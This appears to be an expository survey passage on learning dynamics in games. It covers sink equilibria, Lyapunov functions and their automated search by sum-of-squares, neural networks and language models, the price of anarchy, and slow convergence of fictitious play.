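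*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that sink chain components always exist under the replicator dynamic, and that each contains a sink equilibrium. A natural conjecture was that each attractor contains exactly one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disprove it with examples that include a three-player one. Part of that game gives everyone 1 if an odd number of players choose their second action, and 0 otherwise. If all three choose it with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic gives

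ẇ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

Starting just above 0, w rises towards ½ and stops there, but a tiny push past ½ takes it to 1. In the preference graph, no path leads from w = 0 to w = 1, and in the full game these two profiles belong to different sink equilibria. But any attractor that contains w = 0 must also contain w = 1, so one attractor contains both sink equilibria.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition under which a sink equilibrium of a two-player game determines an attractor. The condition applies to every two-by-two part of the game with exactly one profile outside the sink equilibrium. In each, the gains the two players would get by leaving the profile diagonally opposite the outside one, each moving alone, must sum to zero or less. In Shapley's game one player gains 1 by leaving and the other loses 1, so the condition holds.

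The proof uses a Lyapunov function for the sink equilibrium, the probability V that play lands on a profile outside it. For Shapley's game,

V = x₁y₃ + x₂y₁ + x₃y₂.

For instance, at x = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and y = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), V is about 0.093 and falls at a rate of 0.076. V proves that play near the cycle approaches the cycle, although no Lyapunov function can prove that play converges to the equilibrium of this game.

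*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* later showed that every sink equilibrium that is a simple cycle is an attractor, whatever the payoffs and the number of players. For other sets, the preference graph may not be enough to determine stability. In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) construct a three-player game in which no profitable deviation leads out of a certain set of profiles, but regularised learning drifts away from it. They also give a condition on payoff sizes that guarantees stability.

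A sink equilibrium can also be too large to be informative. In matching pennies, it contains all four profiles. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* shows that it contains every profile in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium.

### Arbitrarily complex learning

Outcomes can be more complex than a cycle. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, prove that the replicator dynamic can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. Given such a system on a space shaped like the set of mixed strategies, an accuracy ε and a length of time T, there is a payoff matrix for which the replicator dynamic, from suitable starting points, stays within ε of a smoothly transformed copy of the system until time T.

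The construction approximates the system's equations with polynomials and rewrites these as a model of competing species. It then adds dimensions so that each species' growth rate depends linearly on the population sizes. A known transformation converts this model into the replicator dynamic, with one action per species plus one extra. The result applies to a single population, or to two players in a symmetric game who start with the same mix of actions.

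Andrade and colleagues exactly embed the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection and a standard example of chaos, in a game with 11 actions. The players' average regret tends to zero while their strategies move chaotically forever. Chaos can also appear in small games. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) describes a chaotic attractor for three populations with two actions each, whose members play both within and across populations.

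Any method that predicts the replicator dynamic in every matrix game would therefore have to predict almost any smooth system, at least over finite times. The approximation theorem alone does not determine long-run behaviour, because two systems that agree until time T can diverge afterwards.

### All games at once

The convergence proofs for particular classes of games still hold, because Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns a single set of rules that must work for every game near Jordan's. They note that uncoupled rules do converge in two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. They explain this by pointing out that knowing a game's class can reveal other players' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, each player's payoffs determine the opponent's, so a rule designed for that class can rely on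 a relationship that does not hold in general.

The strength of this reply depends on how many games of interest belong to such classes. Exact zero-sum and potential games are rare among games with randomly chosen payoffs, and Andrade and colleagues cite simulations in which chaos is typical in more general games. They suggest that builders of multi-agent systems should design the game as well as the learning algorithm. A designer who controls the payoffs can choose a game for which a Lyapunov function is already known.

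## How are Lyapunov functions found, and what does a failed search mean?

Researchers have found most Lyapunov functions for learning dynamics by recognising a useful quantity in the game, such as a potential, a duality gap or a KL divergence. When nobody recognises one, a computer can search for a Lyapunov function. These searches often fail, and it is easy to mistake a failed search for proof that none exists.

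### Existence without a recipe

Converse theorems reverse Lyapunov's theorem by proving that an asymptotically stable rest point has a strict Lyapunov function. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) credits José Luis Massera with the first main theorem of this kind. According to *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015), mathematicians had largely settled whether such functions exist for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s, but how to construct them is still an open research question.

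The usual proof builds V out of the future. Choose a quantity that is zero only at the equilibrium, and add it up along the whole trajectory from the current state. As time passes, less of the trajectory remains, so the total falls. Take the single player whose action A always pays 1 more than B, with ẋ = x(1 − x), and add up the probability of B over all future time:

V = ∫ (1 − x) dt

Since (1 − x)dt = dx/x, this is the integral of 1/x from the current x up to 1, which is −ln x. The construction therefore gives the same KL divergence we used earlier to prove convergence for this player.

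It worked because there was only one variable. In general, evaluating the integral requires knowing the trajectories, and anyone who knew all of them would already know whether they converge. *On a Gradation for Asymptotic Stability* (2026) uses a different formula, which takes the largest value that a running total reaches, but evaluating it also requires knowing each trajectory's future.

So a failed search is no evidence of instability. The function may simply lie outside the family that the computer searched. Matching pennies under the replicator dynamic is a small example. There V must be constant on each of the closed loops that play follows. With e₁ = x − ½ and e₂ = y − ½, the loops are not ellipses, and no quadratic or cubic polynomial is constant on them. At degree four,

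V = e₁² + e₂² − 4e₁²e₂²

works, and it has the same contour lines as the KL divergence. Someone who gave up at degree three would have found nothing, although the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable.

For linear systems, a quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when the rest point is asymptotically stable, so a failed search for one shows that the point is not asymptotically stable. For other systems, a claim of instability needs separate evidence, such as an eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the rest point with a positive real part.

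### Sum-of-squares programming

The best-established automatic search looks for polynomials. It needs learning equations that are polynomials too. The replicator equations are, in every finite game, but smooth Q-learning contains logarithms and best-response dynamics jump. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, set out the method, which goes like this:

1. Choose a degree and write V as a sum of all terms up to that degree, with unknown coefficients.
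2. Compute −dV/dt. This is another polynomial, and the unknowns enter it linearly.
3. Require both V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares of polynomials. This is stricter than requiring that they never be negative, but much easier to check.
4. Write each of them as m · Gm, where m lists simple terms such as 1, x and xy, and G is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such G has no negative eigenvalue. Matching coefficients on both sides gives linear equations.
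5. Hand the problem to a solver. Finding matrices without negative eigenvalues that satisfy linear equations is called semidefinite programming, and efficient software for it exists.

If the solver succeeds, its output is a certificate: the function V and two lists of squares. Anyone can check it by multiplying out.

In a game with several equilibria, the solver has to check a sublevel set V ≤ c instead of the whole strategy space. In the coordination game, V = −ln x − ln y falls exactly where the polynomial 4(x + y) − 2 − 6xy is positive. V is not a polynomial, but V ≤ c is equivalent to the polynomial inequality xy ≥ e^(−c). The solver therefore has to prove that 4(x + y) − 2 − 6xy is positive wherever xy ≥ e^(−c), except at the equilibrium x = y = 1, where it is zero.

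The standard way to do this, as Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, explain, is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of expressions that cannot be negative on the set. Put x = a² and y = b². The product (3ab − 1)(1 − ab) is never negative when xy lies between 1/9 and 1, so we look for a number λ such that

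4(a² + b²) − 2 − 6a²b² − λ(3ab − 1)(1 − ab)

is a sum of squares. Its constant term is λ − 2, so λ must be at least 2. The conditions on G rule out anything larger. At λ = 2 the expression equals 4(a − b)², which gives

4(a² + b²) − 2 − 6a²b² = 4(a − b)² + 2(3ab − 1)(1 − ab).

The right-hand side is positive wherever xy exceeds 1/9, except at (A, A). This is enough to certify the 64% of the square that the earlier basin calculation found for this V.

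Only λ = 2 works, but a solver might return 1.9999999 because of rounding errors. Proving the result requires rounding that value to 2 and checking the identity exactly. The example also took V as given. If the coefficients of V are unknown too, they multiply the unknown λ, and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. A common remedy is to fix one set of unknowns, solve for the other, and alternate.

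The other practical limit is the size of the matrix, which grows quickly with the number of variables. For cubic equations and a V of degree four, Ahmadi and Parrilo's formula gives a matrix with about 220 rows for ten variables and about 172,000 for a hundred.

### Stable systems that defeat the search

In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published a system that is globally asymptotically stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree:

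ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system is stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the solutions, which show why no polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system. As long as y is above 1, x grows. From (10, 10) the state travels out to about (8,100, 1) before it returns to the origin, and from (20, 20) it reaches about (180 million, 1). As the starting point moves farther out, a polynomial's value there grows only like a power of the distance, while the value of x when y reaches 1 grows exponentially. From a distant enough start, the polynomial would therefore have to increase along the way. Ratios of polynomials fail as well.

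This example is less worrying for games than it looks, because it relies on starting points arbitrarily far from the origin, while probabilities stay between 0 and 1. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that the same system has a quadratic V close to the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo also cite a theorem by Matthew Peet that guarantees a polynomial V on bounded regions when convergence is exponential.

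When convergence is slower than exponential, polynomials can fail even next to the equilibrium. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a cubic example in two variables. In polar coordinates it reads

ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, and ends each lap much closer to the origin than it began. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases as the state moves, except at the origin. On each of its contours, the farthest point is about 148 times as far from the origin as the nearest. Liu and Fitzsimmons show that no polynomial of any degree can vary with direction as a Lyapunov function for this system must. The result, which they checked in the proof language Lean, disproves Ahmadi's conjecture that systems of this type (all terms of the same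 degree) always have a polynomial Lyapunov function.

Even when a polynomial V exists, raising the degree is not a reliable way to find it. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) shows that the degree required has no upper limit across cubic systems in two variables. One of its examples has a V with all terms of degree four but none with all terms of degree six. Ahmadi and Parrilo also give a case where a polynomial V exists but the sum-of-squares search at the same degree fails to find it.

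Probably no method can decide stability quickly in every case. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. They take a logic puzzle and build a polynomial that touches zero away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution. They then define a system whose state moves downhill on this polynomial. If the puzzle has no solution, every trajectory descends to the origin. If it has one, there are other rest points arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not asymptotically stable.

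The replicator dynamic is cubic when players with two actions meet in pairs. But the theorem concerns cubic systems in general, and it does not show that any of the hard cases come from games. According to Liu and Fitzsimmons, it was still unknown in July 2026 whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide stability for polynomial systems.

### Neural networks and language models

Checking a candidate is usually easier than finding one, so the candidate can come from an unreliable source. One approach trains a neural network to serve as V. A solver then looks for states that violate the conditions, and these go back into the training data. But the network is hard to check. Fu, Li and You (2026) note in *SLyM* that solvers often run out of time with only four to six variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark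 for this task, in which tools must certify a neural V on rings between two of its contours.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write V as a formula. They had no large supply of solved examples, so they made each one by picking a random V and then generating equations under which it never rises. The model solved 84% of test problems that existing software could also solve. Master's students, given half an hour for three such problems, solved 9%.

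Fu and colleagues use a small language model to propose only the terms of V, then fit the coefficients with a convex program. After the first stage of training, this approach solved 297 of 600 generated systems, compared with 153 when the model also chose the coefficients. For one textbook problem, the full method found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² in place of a published formula with eight terms.

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a function, then uses counterexamples and failed proofs to propose another, up to five times. The benchmark includes safety certificates as well as Lyapunov functions.

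| Search | Test systems | Solved | Sum-of-squares software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarano and colleagues | Random polynomial, 2–3 equations | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| | Random polynomial, 2–5 equations | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| | Random non-polynomial | 12.7% | cannot be used |
| Fu and colleagues | Published control problems | 92 of 109 | 68 |
| | Generated systems | 326 of 600 | 174 (of the 400 it supports) |
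| Cao and colleagues | Mixed benchmark | 81 of 105 | not run on the full set |

The low percentages for random systems may understate how often the search succeeds when a Lyapunov function exists. Alfarano and colleagues discarded systems with an eigenvalue that proves instability, but nobody knows how many of the rest are stable. They also counted every timeout of their checking software as a failure, and the software timed out on 5% to 17% of functions that were correct by construction, depending on the tool and the time limit.

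Researchers also use different standards for calling a system "solved". Fu and colleagues accept a candidate after a mixture of formal and numerical checks, so not every success is a proof. Cao and colleagues require a definite answer from a solver or a complete proof in Lean for every condition. When they applied that standard to older tools, only 11 of the 19 systems those tools had solved still counted as solved. Some of the original checks had tolerated small errors or left out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, even though stability depends on behaviour there.

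Cao and colleagues label a run that finds nothing "search exhaustion". The label is right because the older tools found certificates for two of the systems on which their method failed, at least under those tools' own conditions.

### Searches for learning in games

These benchmarks consist of control problems and generated equations, not learning dynamics. This can matter because Fu and colleagues build V from powers, products, exponentials, sines and cosines, so their method cannot produce a KL divergence, which needs a logarithm. It could still produce the degree-four polynomial for matching pennies.

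Researchers have, however, applied the older optimisation methods to games. Cai and colleagues studied extragradient, in which players take a trial step and then use the payoffs there to choose the real one. The duality gap can rise from one round to the next, even in simple zero-sum games, so they used the tangent residual, which measures how strongly payoffs still push the players in directions that the strategy space allows. They proved with a sum-of-squares program that this residual never rises. The certificate was an identity of degree eight in 27 variables, which they later replaced with a much simpler proof. For the optimistic version of gradient play, they could not show that the residual always falls, so they used the software to search for a correction term and found one. Both algorithms' current strategies therefore converge in zero-sum games, with a duality gap that shrinks at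 least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds.

Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, searched for quadratic certificates for gradient play in which the two players take turns. The solver found no certificate covering one or two rounds. It found solutions for three or more rounds, but only to within rounding error. They did not treat these solutions as a proof. With help from the language model GPT 5.6 Sol, they used patterns in the numbers to derive a theorem by hand, then checked it in Lean.

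The energy function is the squared distance from equilibrium minus a small term that accounts for the players updating in turn. In matching pennies, it stays constant as long as play avoids the edge of the strategy space, so play circles without spiralling outwards. Contact with the edge can raise the energy, but the proof bounds the total of these increases. Therefore, in every zero-sum matrix game, the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks as 1/K if the step size is small enough for that game. The current strategies need not converge. In matching pennies, if one player starts at 75% heads and the other at 50%, the gap of the current strategies never drops below 0.5 for any step size up to 0.5. At a step size of 0.5, the gap of the average strategies is at most 0.025 after 100 rounds.

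Language models have also begun to help with convergence proofs. For *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026), GPT-6.0 Astra refined one convergence argument, extended another from two-action games to larger ones, and helped construct a counterexample. The researchers substantially rewrote its contributions and filled "nontrivial logical gaps".

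## What does a stability theorem leave out about outcomes?

Finding a suitable Lyapunov function proves that learning converges, but the outcome may be bad for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, for example, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Learning can converge to mutual defection, even though both players would get more if they both cooperated.

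Let x and y be the players' probabilities of cooperating. Defecting earns the first player 1 + 4y and cooperating earns 3y, so the replicator dynamic is

ẋ = −x(1 − x)(1 + y), ẏ = −y(1 − y)(1 + x).

For V, take the sum of the two players' odds of cooperating, x/(1 − x) + y/(1 − y). Then

dV/dt = −(1 + y) x/(1 − x) − (1 + x) y/(1 − y) ≤ −V.

V is zero only at mutual defection, so play converges there from every interior start. If two players begin by cooperating 99% of the time, their expected payoffs fall from 2.99 each to 1.

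The total payoff is 2 + 3x + 3y − 2xy, which is higher when either player cooperates more. From every interior start, both probabilities fall at every moment, so the total does too. The total minus 2 is therefore another Lyapunov function that could be used to prove convergence to mutual defection.

The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential, which rises by 2 when one player leaves mutual cooperation and by 1 when the other follows. But the first switch lowers the second player's payoff by 3, and the second switch lowers the first player's by 4. The potential leaves out these losses because it tracks only the gain of the player who switches. Learning raised everyone's payoffs in the coordination game only because the potential there equaled each player's payoff.

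Low regret does not guarantee a good outcome either. At mutual defection neither player has any regret, because cooperating alone would have given that player a payoff of 0. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that, in certain congestion games, average regret can vanish as fast as 1/K over K rounds while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round, meaning one that some other action always beats. The players keep switching between different dominated actions, so no single fixed action would have done better. In the proof, an adversary picks the algorithms to produce this behavior, so the result concerns what low regret can guarantee, and ordinary learning rules need not behave this way.

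### Bad equilibria that learners avoid

Economists and computer scientists often measure the harm from selfish play by the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games with linear delays, the standard bound is 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues ask whether learners would ever reach the worst equilibria in the games that attain this bound.

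In one of these games, three players each have a good and a bad option. Each player's loss is 2 if all choose the good one and 5 if all choose the bad one. Let g₁ and g₂ be the probabilities with which a player's two opponents choose the good option. The player's expected loss is 2(g₁ + g₂) higher from the bad option than from the good one. If both opponents always choose the bad option, the two losses are equal, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium. From any interior start, however, all three players move towards the good option, so they never approach the bad equilibrium, where the loss is 5/2 times as high.

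A small change in costs can make the bad equilibrium strict, and therefore asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. Piliouras and colleagues point out that its basin of attraction would still be negligible. A local stability theorem would not distinguish this equilibrium from the good one.

The price of anarchy can also understate how bad outcomes are under learning. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is the pth power of its share of the traffic. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimizes the average delay. Suppose drivers learn by exponential weights in rounds, and let a be the learning rate times the delay when everyone takes the same road. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the even split is stable if a is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. Above that threshold, traffic ends up alternating between two uneven splits, and as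 a grows, the average delay tends to 2ᵖ times the minimum. For p = 4, the threshold is 8. At a = 16, about 99.97% of drivers take one road in one round and the other road in the next, and the average delay is already almost 16 times the minimum.

### Which stable equilibrium?

Both strict equilibria of the coordination game are asymptotically stable, so stability alone does not distinguish the one with a payoff of 2 from the one with a payoff of 1. Panageas and Piliouras define the average price of anarchy as the best possible payoff divided by the average payoff over random starts. In this game, the average payoff under the replicator dynamic is 1.74, which gives an average price of anarchy of 1.15.

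They then give one match a payoff of w and the other a payoff of 1. The ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as w rises, because the equilibrium with payoff 1 still exists. The average version never exceeds 1.21, because play reaches the better equilibrium from nearly all starting points when w is large. Similarly, when N players choose among N identical machines and want to avoid crowding, the worst equilibrium gets steadily worse as N grows, but almost every starting point leads to one player per machine.

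The worse equilibrium can have the larger basin. In the stag hunt that Panageas and Piliouras study, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Matching the other player's choice is therefore better by 1 if that player hunts the stag and by 2 if that player hunts hares. These differences are the same as in the coordination game, so the replicator equations are the same too. But in the stag hunt, the basin that covers 74% of the square belongs to the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hares, and the average payoff is 2.79 out of a possible 5.

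The learning rule matters as well. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, compare a family of rules that includes gradient descent and the replicator dynamic. In a restricted class of games, Sakos and colleagues find that gradient descent gives better average results if and only if the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one that pays most. One can check this in the two games above, where gradient play has a straight ridge, x + y = 2/3, in the coordination game:

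| Learning rule | Basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium | Average payoff, coordination game | Average payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 73.6% | 1.74 | 2.79 |
| Gradient | 77.8% | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| Best response | 83.3% | 1.83 | 2.50 |

These averages assume that every starting point is equally likely. Software agents often start with equal probabilities on all actions. When they do, the outcome depends only on which basin contains that point. In the stag hunt, this point lies in the basin of the worse equilibrium under all three rules.

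Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the ratio, even though it changes neither how the players learn nor the basins. Suppose the costs in the coordination game are 1 at the better equilibrium, 2 at the other and 3 for miscoordination. The average cost under the replicator dynamic is 1.26, or 26% above the best. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost makes the average 27 times the best. Piliouras and colleagues prove that shifts of this kind can make the average price of anarchy arbitrarily large. It is safer to report the basins and the payoffs themselves.

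Some researchers try to steer play into a chosen basin. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tests agents that account for how their behaviour affects what others learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where strategies with memory make many outcomes stable, these agents reached cooperation 32–37% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that ignored this effect.

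### When a Lyapunov function gives a speed

Knowing that V falls does not tell us how fast it falls. For that we need to compare its rate of fall with V itself. If

dV/dt ≤ −cV

for some constant c > 0, then e^(ct)V can never rise, so V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct). The prisoner's dilemma satisfies this with c = 1. Players who start out cooperating 99% of the time have odds of 99, so after ten time units each cooperates less than 0.5% of the time. The exponential rates for zero-sum games came from the same inequality.

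A weaker inequality gives a slower rate. For example, if dV/dt = −V³, V falls only as 1/√t. If V almost stops falling somewhere along the way, no single c works for the whole basin. In the coordination game, if both players start with a probability of A one millionth above 1/3, they take about 18 time units to reach 1/2. Starting a thousand times closer to 1/3 adds another 10.

### Potential games that take millions of rounds

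Delays can be far longer when players act on their whole history. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct two-player games in which both players always get the same payoff. With four actions each, the payoffs are

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
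| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 7 form a spiral, and at each payoff below 7, one player can move play to the next by changing only their own action. The only equilibrium is at 7. If play starts at 1 and players keep their current action when there is a tie, fictitious play spends 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds at the first six payoffs, and first reaches 7 in round 1,026.

The steps get longer because a player switches only when the new action would have earned more over the entire past. Before the last switch, the column player's current action has a lead of 845, and the better action gains only 1 per round on it. By the same calculation, the players first reach the best outcome after about 4.7 million rounds with six actions and about 110 billion with eight. Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows faster than exponentially in the number of actions,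 however the players break ties.

Time in best-response dynamics grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 4.7 million rounds are only about 15 units of time. A differential equation can therefore look fast when the algorithm it describes is slow. The delay does the players little harm in the six-action game, where they receive a payoff of 10 in 90% of those rounds, compared with 11 at the best outcome.

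Softer rules can be slow for the same reason. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, study regularised learning, which includes exponential weights. If the step size η is small enough, they show that the potential Φ never falls and that

Φ_next − Φ ≥ |x_next − x|²/(2η)

where x lists both players' mixes. This looks like the inequality we need, but it compares the rise in potential with how far the players move, and they may barely move while they are still far from equilibrium. If one action has earned 1 more than another for 100 units of time under the replicator dynamic, the advantage must be reversed for about another 100 before the two are equally likely again.

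In a variant of the spiral game, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that regularised learning can take exponentially many rounds to come reasonably close to equilibrium, even if the step size shrinks. With n players who have two actions each, fictitious play can take doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2ⁿ). Gradient descent, by contrast, responds to current payoffs, and the potential gives it a useful rate. About 1/ε² rounds are enough to reduce the possible gain from deviating to ε.

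### Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game. Her proof guarantees only very slow convergence. If the players have m and n actions, the duality gap after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every such game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows where the square root comes from. With a fixed rule for ties, both players choose the same action in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. After r runs they have played t = r² rounds, and the highest cumulative payoff has grown in proportion to r. Dividing that payoff by the number of rounds gives a gap proportional to 1/r, or 1/√t. After 900 rounds the gap is about 0.044.

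Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan disproved a strong form of the conjecture in 2014, but their proof relied on an adversary who broke ties between best replies to slow convergence. Karlin's rate could still have held for games without ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, ruled this out with a ten-action game in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3) and ties occur only in the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and play in each copy undoes some of the progress made in the others.

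In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be slower still. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at k = 2 but 100 million at k = 4, where each player has 20 actions. So no fixed negative power of t bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. The paper leaves open which games have Karlin's rate, beyond a few known families such as generalised rock-paper-scissors, and how slowly play can converge for a given number of actions.

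Continuous fictitious play keeps its 1/t rate in every one of these games, so the slowdown comes entirely from playing in rounds.

### No fast rule for every game

These delays come from particular learning rules. In a zero-sum game, a slow rule can be replaced with linear programming, which finds equilibria quickly. In general games, finding a Nash equilibrium is itself a hard problem, even with two players, as *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes.

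If PPAD is as hard as computer scientists believe, no learning rule whose rounds are easy to compute can reach equilibrium in every game within a polynomial number of rounds. Biggar and colleagues stress that this does not exclude a rule that always converges but sometimes needs exponentially many rounds. The limit also concerns the worst case, so learning may still be quick in the games people care about.

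### Before play settles

When convergence is slow, play along the way may matter more than the limit. A Lyapunov function restricts that play because V can never exceed its starting value. In matching pennies started from (0.8, 0.5), the KL divergence never exceeds 0.223, so each player's expected payoff stays between −0.2 and 0.2. That payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1) for the first player and the negative of this for the second. These bounds hold for every choice of exploration rates, including zero, at which play never converges.

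Whether such a bound helps or hurts the players depends on V. In the coordination game, V is the shortfall from the best payoff, so players who start with even mixes under the replicator dynamic can never earn less than their initial 0.75 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff itself can serve as V, so the players together never again earn as much as they did at the start.
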